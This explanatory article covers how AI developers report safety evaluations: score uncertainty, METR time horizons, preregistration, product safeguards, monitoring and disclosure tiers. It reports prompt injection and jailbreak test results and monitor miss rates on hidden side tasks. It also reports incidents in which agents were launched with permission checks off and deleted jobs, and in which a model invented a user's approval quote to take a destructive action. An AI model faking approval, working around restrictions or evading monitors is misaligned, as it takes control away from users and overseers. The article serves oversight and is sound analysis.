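More attempts reduce only *W*/*K*. In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the squared standard error by a third, and six reduce it by five ninths. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

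Tasks can also be related. If the evaluators made their 40 networks by varying eight designs, a model that can break into one network can probably break into its variants. The evaluators should then use a clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within each group of variants, and report the number of groups. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

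The usual interval is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked it on simulated results with a known success rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail the next one too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 0 successes in 20 independent tasks runs from 0 to about 16%. That upper limit should be much less reassuring than a score of "0%" to a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability.

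When two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators should calculate the difference on each task and then the standard error of their average. Suppose a new model breaks into 12 of 40 networks and its predecessor into 7, with one attempt each. If the new model broke into the same 7 and 5 more, the standard error of the 12.5-point gap is about 5 points. If the two models broke into entirely different networks, the standard error is about 11 points, and the evidence of progress is much weaker. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report gives each model's result on each task.

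### A fixed benchmark or a wider class of tasks

A score can describe how a model does on the tasks in a test or how it would do on similar tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

The same results can estimate benchmark accuracy precisely and generalized accuracy only roughly. A model that always passes 12 of 40 tasks and always fails the rest has a benchmark accuracy of 30%, with no apparent uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is also about 30%, but with a standard error of about 7 points, because another 40 tasks might have been easier or harder. In Miller's formula, the variance between tasks, *V*, contributes to the standard error of generalized accuracy but not to that of benchmark accuracy.

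Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the benchmark) but not in generalized accuracy (on questions of that kind). A report that calls one model better should therefore specify which accuracy it means.

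The usual standard error formula, *s*/√*n*, suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also used generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate a model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

Their method also shows where the uncertainty comes from. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. Results on the tables varied more from question to question, so adding questions would do more to improve the estimate. On the logical arguments, the models were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, so extra attempts would help more there than on the tables.

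Safety claims are usually about generalized accuracy, since an attacker will not choose a target from the evaluators' 40 networks. But the formula assumes the tasks are a random sample of the wider class, and evaluators normally choose them by hand. If all 40 networks are easier than real ones, the interval will be centred on the wrong value, however narrow it is.

### How consistently an agent succeeds

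*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents get the same result each time (consistency), cope with small changes (robustness), know when they are likely to fail (predictability), and avoid serious harm when they do fail (safety). The Princeton team ran 15 models five times on each task, using 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

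For each task, they calculated consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so readers need the success rate to interpret the score. Five runs are too few to measure consistency precisely. A model that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, although its true consistency is 0.

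All 15 models had low consistency. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled the tool faults the team introduced well, but some did much worse when the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

Sensitivity to wording matters for safety tests because an attacker can try many versions of a request. Evaluators who use only one version may underestimate what the model can do, even if they run it a hundred times. They should repeat at least some tasks with different wording and report the results separately.

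Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, each with one harness, so the models might rank differently on other benchmarks or harnesses. They excluded safety from the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure. Safety evaluators should likewise report the worst failures separately.

Making the model less random does not solve this problem. Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Results can still vary at that setting because of rounding in the calculations and changes in server load. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation, because doing so can change the model's behaviour. A question the model answers correctly 60% of the time can become one it always gets right, and a question it answers correctly 40% of the time can become one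 it always gets wrong. The score is then easier to repeat but no more accurate. Evaluators should normally keep the temperature that users or attackers would have, and report it.

### How the analysis can change the result

A confidence interval usually reflects variation in the tasks and attempts, but not the evaluators' choices about how to analyse them. METR's time horizons are a good example because METR publishes its code and data and has tested several alternative analyses itself.

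In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its curves of success rate against task length too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then analysed the same data in other reasonable ways, and the highest estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the lowest.

In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which raised the horizon estimate.

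The choice of tasks mattered even more. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mainly from removing a handful of optimisation tasks, a type of work at which the model is unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which makes contamination a less likely explanation. METR found that most reasonable alternatives gave results within its published confidence intervals, which were already very wide.

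Outsiders have used METR's data to make further checks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from one person or is an estimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's own rough correction for errors in the human times instead suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models. The rate of growth seems much more certain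 than any single horizon, since ErnestScribbler's adjustments changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

These checks needed METR's results for each task but not the tasks themselves, most of which are private. Other evaluators could share the same kind of data and show their main result under two or three reasonable analyses. Sharing the method can also help readers find mistakes. Four readers found one in an early version of Rabanser and colleagues' consistency calculation, and the team acknowledged those readers in the final paper.

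### Preregistration

When several analyses are reasonable, a developer can choose the one that makes its model look safest. It can also leave out whole tests. Carro and colleagues point out that some of the largest developers disclose very little in their recent system cards about why they chose the benchmarks they report, or whether they ran others.

Their protocol, PREP-Eval, addresses this with preregistration, which is common in medical trials. Evaluators set out their goals, design the test, write a detailed plan, and register all of this before they run the test. They can still change the plan, but they must document and justify each change when they report the results.

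For the 40 networks, the plan would name the tasks and model version and set the budget, number of attempts, scoring rules, grounds for excluding an attempt, main analysis, and any thresholds. If the evaluators later found that three networks were broken, they could exclude them, explain why, and report the score with and without them.

A developer could get around preregistration by running the test privately and registering a plan only after it liked the results. The report should therefore disclose any earlier runs. An outside body could also keep a dated copy of the plan, and keep it private if it contained dangerous details. Carro and colleagues' evidence that preregistration reduces false findings comes from other sciences, but preregistration would probably help here too, because developers have a similar incentive to report favourable results.

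### When outsiders cannot rerun the test

Outsiders need the same model and the same tasks to rerun a test, and they often have neither. Companies update and withdraw models, and rarely share early snapshots or versions without safeguards. Evaluators keep tasks secret to prevent contamination or avoid helping attackers.

Several partial remedies exist:

- **Stored models.** A developer could keep each tested snapshot for a stated period and let an outside body rerun a sample of the tasks on it. This would be the most direct check, but the outside body would need secure access and enough money for the runs.
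- **Held-out tasks.** If evaluators publish some of their tasks and keep the rest private, outsiders can at least rerun the public part. SecureBio has committed to disclosing which of its tests are public, which it shares with collaborators, and which it keeps to itself.
- **Sealed test data.** An independent body can hold the tasks and run the models itself, so that developers never see the data.
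- **Logs shown to a reviewer.** A reviewer can check the scoring and exclusions without rerunning anything, but cannot tell from the logs of one run whether a second would give the same score.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme that began in July 2026, is an example of sealed testing. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute their own data, and NIST will test leading models on it. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test agents for dangerous capabilities, though the same arrangement could work for such tests. But sealing the tasks means fewer people can notice a broken one, so the body that holds them should let independent experts inspect them.

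### Changing a test: Time Horizon 1.1

Evaluators sometimes have to change a test, because models outgrow it or the tasks turn out to have faults. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how to report this. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, which AISI developed. It then retested models and published the old and new horizons together. These are some of them, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

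| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

Because METR had changed both the tasks and the software, readers could not tell from these figures which change had made the difference. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizon with either set of software. METR concluded that most of the change came from the new tasks and random variation.

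METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed a different harness, and others were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR disclosed that it had tested two older models on the new tasks only with Vivaria, before their developers withdrew them. For the earliest models, METR kept the original estimates and labelled the combined trend as a hybrid.

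Version 1.1 also shortened METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new figure lies within the old confidence interval, but METR warns that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, so the two versions do not measure exactly the same thing.

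METR also disclosed a remaining weakness. It had increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26.

Even a well-documented change to a test can cause confusion later. After METR adopted version 1.1, its main page on time horizons still used GPT-5's original figure of about 2 hours 17 minutes in one explanation, although the new estimate was more than an hour longer. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so anyone who quotes a time horizon should also give the test version.

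## Describing the safeguards, monitoring and access limits of the released product

Even a repeatable result applies only to the system the evaluators tested. Customers rarely use exactly that system, and a developer may sell several versions with different filters, tools, permissions and usage limits. A report should therefore compare the tested system with each released version.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ in access as well as in safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1 directly. This table compares both with the system in Anthropic's hacking capability tests:

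| | Hacking capability tests | Fable 5.1 as released | Mythos 5.1 as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Final snapshot | Same model, but an older one answers flagged requests | Same model |
| Tools | Supplied for each test | Vary by product, from chat to coding and browser agents | Vary by access route |
| Permissions | Attack the supplied software in a closed environment | Vary by product; Claude Code checks actions automatically by default | Vary by access route; in Claude Security, a person reviews suggested patches |
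| Filters | Off | On for hacking, biology and AI development | Relaxed in the user's approved field |
| Monitoring | Software reviews records afterwards | Live, with review afterwards | Not described separately |
| Users | Evaluators | General public | Vetted users; business customers through Claude Security |
| Rate limits | Set for each test, such as 300 turns or six hours | Not given with the results | Not given with the results |

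The hacking scores are therefore relevant to vetted security researchers and to anyone who gets past Fable 5.1's filters, but not to ordinary Fable 5.1 users.

"Mythos 5.1" also comes in more than one configuration. Vetted biologists get looser biology filters through one programme, and Anthropic planned to offer looser hacking filters through another. All of Anthropic's Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. For each configuration, a report should state which filters the developer relaxes, how it vets users, roughly how many it has admitted, and whether it can withdraw access. The number of users matters because any of their accounts could be stolen or shared.

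Rate limits are easy to leave out of a report, but they can change how dangerous a capability is. If a model breaks into a server in 2% of attempts, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average. That takes about an hour with a limit of 1,000 attempts a day, but five days with a limit of 10, which gives the developer much longer to notice.

### Tests that are looser or stricter than the product

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent and as an agent that operates a computer, without the additional safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Customers get the model with the additional safeguards, so the low refusal rate probably overstates how much help an attacker could get from the product. Measuring the refusal rate of the released product would show how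 much difference the safeguards make.

A product can also be more capable than the tested system. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. According to 4o4-ai.pages.dev, which summarises OpenAI's report, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro version's. That seems reasonable for refusals, which extra computation may not change much. It is harder to defend for dangerous capabilities, because a model just below a threshold could cross it with more computing power.

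### When another model answers

Fable 5.1's hacking filter has two stages. Software first examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything related to hacking to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block it. Opus 4.8 usually answers the blocked hacking requests, and Claude Opus 5 answers requests blocked for biology or AI development, so a full description of Fable 5.1 has to cover those two models as well.

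These substitutions can affect tests that are not about hacking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5. But the hacking filter had sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

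The zero is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 resists such attacks, because the filter may have removed the hardest ones. The 9.26% is more relevant to customers, since their requests pass through the same filter. An additional filter for hidden instructions, which Anthropic runs in many of its products, cut the rate to 2.05%. The rate in ordinary use may be even lower, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios.

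The hacking filter sent coding requests to an older model, which left users more exposed to hidden instructions. Anthropic discloses this and is working on how its filters interact. It also found that Fable 5.1 with these substitutions behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic would have missed both problems if it had tested only the new model.

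Anthropic published hacking results for Opus 4.8, with and without safeguards, in that model's report. The Fable 5.1 report refers readers there, but it would be better to repeat the main figures, since they describe what Fable 5.1's users get.

### What an agent product can reach

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, is an early report on an agent product, which combined a research tool, a remote browser, a command line with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI added safeguards because the command line and a larger user base created new risks. It also applied its High-level safeguards for biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

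A test of the model alone would have missed much of this, including what the agent might do with a user's private files. A report should state what the agent can read and change with each tool.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a more specialised product, GPT-6 Cyber, for cybersecurity work. A cybersecurity agent would be of little use if it refused most hacking requests, as a general agent can, so its safety depends more on who may use it, which systems it may access, and how the developer checks that the user has permission to test them. Readers would need to know which network destinations such a product can reach, or at least the rule that determines them, because "limited network access" would be too vague. Four days later, OpenAI announced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads. If a developer relies on a tool like this as a safeguard, the developer's report should state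 who can stop an agent and how quickly.

### What to disclose about monitoring

Companies often describe their monitoring very briefly. In its summary of voluntary commitments, Anthropic states that it regularly updates its detection methods based on how people use its models. That could be true of almost any large developer, and it gives readers no idea what the company would catch. A report should instead give:

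- The share of activity covered, for each product and for internal use.
- Whether monitoring is live or happens afterwards. Live monitoring can block a harmful answer, while later review can only limit the damage or prevent a repeat.
- Whether software or people do the reviewing, and how many flagged cases people read.
- How long the company keeps records. It can search for a newly discovered problem only in records it still has. Privacy is a good reason to delete ordinary conversations early, but the report should give the period.
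- What triggers action, what the action is, and how long it takes.
- Known misses and false alarms.
- Which customers, staff or contractors are exempt.

Monitoring can cover only a small share of activity. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in a part of its activity that it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, random sampling would have only about an 18% chance of including any conversation from a misuse campaign of 100 conversations.

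A report should disclose a filter's miss rate and false alarm rate together, because a company can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 10 million requests are harmful, the filter flags 99 of them along with about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. If staff have time to read 500 flags chosen at random, they will probably find about five of the harmful requests. The monitoring as a whole would then find about 5% of harmful requests, even though the filter catches 99%.

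Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin, so its filters block more legitimate security work than Opus 5's do. This hinders defenders, and a report should state how often it happens. Frequent blocking may also lead customers to ask for exemptions.

Exemptions can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology filters did not cover those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors may be less likely than the public to misuse a model, and the number of chats is not evidence that anyone did. But a reader told during those months that Anthropic's strongest models had biology filters would reasonably have assumed that they covered everyone without a specific exemption. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report, after the gap had ended.

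Monitoring can also show whether the tests examined the right threats. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and argues that AI helps attackers throughout an operation, not only with writing exploits. A developer whose hacking tests mostly measure exploit writing should therefore broaden them. The report covers only the cases Anthropic detected, so it cannot show how common misuse is.

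### Evidence that safeguards work

If testers report finding no way past the safeguards, the safeguards may be strong or the testers may not have tried very hard. OpenAI recommends disclosing the attack, configuration, methods and effort. A report should also state whether the developer fixed any flaws and whether anyone retested the safeguards afterward.

Anthropic discloses much of this for Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards. Besides the 74 hours of testing by Trajectory Labs, the testing company 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker sent 100 requests for harmful information and 100 for information that could serve good or bad purposes. It got useful answers to two requests, both from the second group.

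These results suggest that casual attackers would get little from Fable 5.1. They are less informative about determined attackers, because 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person and a criminal group could spend months.

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaches. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic judged that one was permitted work. In four of the others, the testers obtained a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little. If this expectation is wrong, the safeguards let through real help. Anthropic could check by giving the same testers the same tasks and time with only the less capable model.

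Anthropic also states that it found no "critical severity" jailbreaks (methods of getting around the safeguards). It rates a jailbreak's severity by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The statement doesn't rule out undiscovered jailbreaks or known ones that are less severe. A report should also give the number of less severe jailbreaks found.

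The same safeguards can look strong or weak depending on whether a report counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. In Gray Swan's coding test with the extra filter on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and in 36 scenarios. The number of scenarios matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

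Attacks written in advance are an easier test. Anthropic tried 110 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with its strongest safeguards none did. But the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the new safeguards. Anthropic usefully discloses that customers cannot use the version without safeguards in the product it tested.

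Retesting has the same weakness if the testers only repeat old attacks. Suppose they find six ways past a filter and the developer blocks all six. Repeating those six shows only that the developer fixed the known flaws. If the testers get another 40 hours and find two new ways past it, readers learn much more about how hard the filter is to beat. A report can give these numbers, along with the dates and the severity of each flaw, without describing the methods.

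Evaluators also need to confirm the configuration from their logs. Gray Swan found that some tests in earlier Anthropic reports were labeled "without thinking" although the models had been reasoning, because a default setting had changed and the testers had not set it themselves. The same mislabeling could happen with a filter.

### Use inside the company

Employees often use a model before its release, sometimes with fewer filters and with access to more sensitive systems than any customer has. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that some forms of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. A report that covered only the public product would leave out internal use, where the developer thinks this risk is greater.

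The developer should disclose when internal use began, what review preceded it, which systems the model could reach, and which filters and monitors were on. It should also describe serious incidents. ai.rud.is recounts one from Anthropic's report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging or monitoring that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

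Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The wider monitoring is an improvement, but the report should identify which uses remain unmonitored, because the deletions happened where there was no monitoring.

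A report should describe even monitored use carefully. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but 0.01% of 100 million responses would be 10,000. In one case, a destructive action required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Listing "user approval required" as a safeguard would have been misleading, because the model could fabricate the approval.

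The monitor's quality matters as much as its coverage. Mythos 5.1's success rate at hidden side tasks is an estimate of how often Anthropic's monitor misses them. That rate was 13.9% with reasoning on and 22% with reasoning off. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached 15% against an older monitor. Anthropic argues that its better monitor has roughly kept pace with its more capable model, which fits the 13.9% figure better than the 22%. Developers should measure the miss rate again whenever they change the model or the monitor.

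### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone can run a copy. Users can remove its filters and retrain it not to refuse requests. The developer cannot monitor those copies, limit their use or recall them. If the developer also offers the model through its own website, the report should not count the website's filters as protection for the downloadable version.

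The most important result for such a model is its capability after a competent attacker has removed the refusals. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on release but only 3% after $200 of retraining, the first figure is almost irrelevant to a determined attacker. The report should state how much data, money and expertise the evaluators used to retrain the model, and whether they only removed refusals or also tried to teach it dangerous skills.

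The EU Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, similarly requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way a company distributes its model, and lists retraining as one kind of attack. It also suggests that companies can open access in stages, for example by not publishing the model for download at first. This gives them time to learn from real use before a release they cannot reverse.

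A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because people can already download equally capable models. That can be a good argument, but the report should name those models and compare them with the developer's own on the same dangerous tasks, with refusals removed from all of them.

### Changes after release

A model report can become out of date even if the model doesn't change. Claude Code, for example, used to ask users to approve each action by default. The default is now an automatic mode, in which software blocks actions that look dangerous. This may be safer than relying on a tired user who approves everything, but tests of the old default no longer describe what most new users get.

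Safeguards can change within days. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its report described a safeguard that made the model less effective at developing advanced AI systems and did not show users when it was doing so. Outsiders testing the model's AI research ability could have recorded a low score without knowing why. Two days later, Anthropic updated the report to describe a different safeguard, which sends such requests to an Opus model. Anyone who had tested the first version would have needed to check whether their results still applied.

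Anthropic disclosed the change in a dated changelog, which also covered spelling and formatting. A changelog should put changes to safeguards first and list the results they affect. The developer should also keep old versions of the report online, so that readers can see the claims made at the time of release.

The European Commission's Code gives a useful set of reasons for updating a report, including:

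- The model's abilities or behaviour change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per task.
- People begin to use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into new kinds of system.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

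Under the Code, a company that deliberately changes a model in such a way must update its report before releasing the change. It must also normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. These updates go to the regulator, but the same triggers would work well for public reports. A developer should also update its public report when it changes filters, default permissions or access tiers. When Anthropic admits security researchers to Mythos 5.1, for example, the model's hacking results will apply to a new group of users even if the model stays the same.

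An incident at one company can be reason enough for another to review its own records and update its reports. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It published its first findings nine days after that disclosure. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Model reports from before July gave readers no reason to expect these incidents, so those for models still on sale should at least link to the new assessment.

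## Stating limitations, disagreements and what was withheld

Even an up-to-date report has gaps in its evidence, and some may be large enough to change its conclusion. Readers can identify those gaps only if the developer separates them from routine caveats. Readers also need to know whether any reviewer disagreed and what the developer deliberately left out.

### Turning a caveat into a useful limitation

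Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into 12 of 40 test networks, which is below its rule-out threshold of 50%. It adds this caveat:

> Budget constraints may have led us to underestimate the model's capabilities.

That is true of almost any test, so readers can do nothing with it. A useful limitation names the gap, the direction and likely size of its effect, the conclusion it could change, and what would resolve it:

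> Ten of the 28 failed attempts ended because the model reached its limit of 10 million tokens. We repeated two of them with 50 million tokens, and the model succeeded in one, which would raise the score from 30% to 32.5%. If it also succeeded in the other eight, the score would be 52.5%, above our threshold. We therefore cannot yet conclude that the model lacks this ability. Repeating the other eight attempts would show whether the score exceeds the threshold with a limit of 50 million tokens.

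At $10 per attempt, those eight runs would cost $80, so the developer should do them before release. Readers of the vague caveat would not have learned that the conclusion was under threat or that the threat could be removed cheaply.

Evaluators often cannot remove a limitation, but they can show how much it matters. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the benchmark result behind this estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable analyses, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and when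 it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. A reader who saw only the interval would have dismissed a figure like 1.2 too quickly.

METR also treated informal polls of Anthropic's staff as very loose evidence. On average, staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, so the company's models won't necessarily improve 12 times faster.

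### What would change the conclusion

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives several limitations of its misalignment assessment their own headings. Two of these limitations are that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. These headings are useful because each identifies a belief that the conclusion depends on.

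The report should then state what observation would show that the belief is wrong. For hidden capabilities, a developer could commit to reopening its assessment if the model scored 15 points lower on dangerous tasks than on harmless tasks requiring the same skills. The condition has to be plausible, and someone has to check for it. A vague condition, such as "We would reconsider if we found evidence of serious risk", commits the developer to almost nothing.

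A report should also say how long its conclusion is likely to hold. Suppose a model scores 45% against a rule-out threshold of 50%, and the developer expects better harnesses to add about 10 points within six months. The developer may be right that the model is below the threshold today, but it should give a date by which it will test again.

METR (2026) found a gap of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and recommended reporting evidence that would give earlier warning. Six months later, in November, METR assessed that kind of speed-up.

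The report should also give the number of working days between the last important result and the release decision, and list any tests that finished after that decision. A developer that receives its last biology result the evening before a launch has little time to investigate anything unexpected.

Outside evaluators should disclose their own time limits. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and called its assessment preliminary. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. These details are more useful than a statement that "external experts evaluated the model before release".

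### Disagreements among reviewers

A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A summary that mentioned only METR's agreement would be accurate but misleading.

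METR mainly criticised a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. It thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative, which can matter in a small survey. If eight people answer "no" and one leaves the question blank, reporting nine negative answers hides the possibility that the ninth person would have said "yes".

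METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. Other reviewers should also publish their original reviews. If a developer fixes its report after criticism and only the final review is published, readers cannot tell how weak the first argument was or what the reviewer contributed.

Reviewers may also disagree with one another. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's figures on how much code its staff were producing to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output. According to a note at the top, this is Kwa's opinion, others at METR disagree, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Such a note takes almost no effort to write. In a model report, it should also state how many people disagreed, which conclusion they preferred and which assumption they rejected.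 It need not name them, since staff may speak more freely if they know the company will not publish their names.

In METR's November assessment, most, but not all, of the team supported the estimate of about two. METR also said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers need both facts, because a team can agree on a very uncertain estimate or split between two confident ones.

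### What may be withheld, and from whom

Some details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker, and even general descriptions may draw attention to a promising method. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* responds to this problem by sorting information about biology tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
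| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, the models tested, a redacted sample question, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency | Ways to exploit a specific model, training data and private datasets |

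The public tier includes much of what readers need. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold a laboratory protocol or a working jailbreak, but not the number of runs or the human baseline. The Forum recommends publishing baselines.

The Forum puts elicitation details in the second tier because they could help people misuse a model, although it acknowledges that many experts want them published. It suggests that developers might publish the hours of effort or the general approach. Developers could also publish how much elicitation raised the score. A sentence such as "About 120 hours of work on the harness raised the score from 18% to 30%" gives an attacker little help, but it lets readers see that the first score was far below what the model could do.

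The appropriate tier can depend on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. If the model has crossed a threshold, evaluators may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. This makes sense because records of a successful attack are more dangerous than those of a failed one. But it also lets the developer call an awkward result hazardous after seeing it. To prevent that, the developer should decide before the test what it will publish under each outcome.

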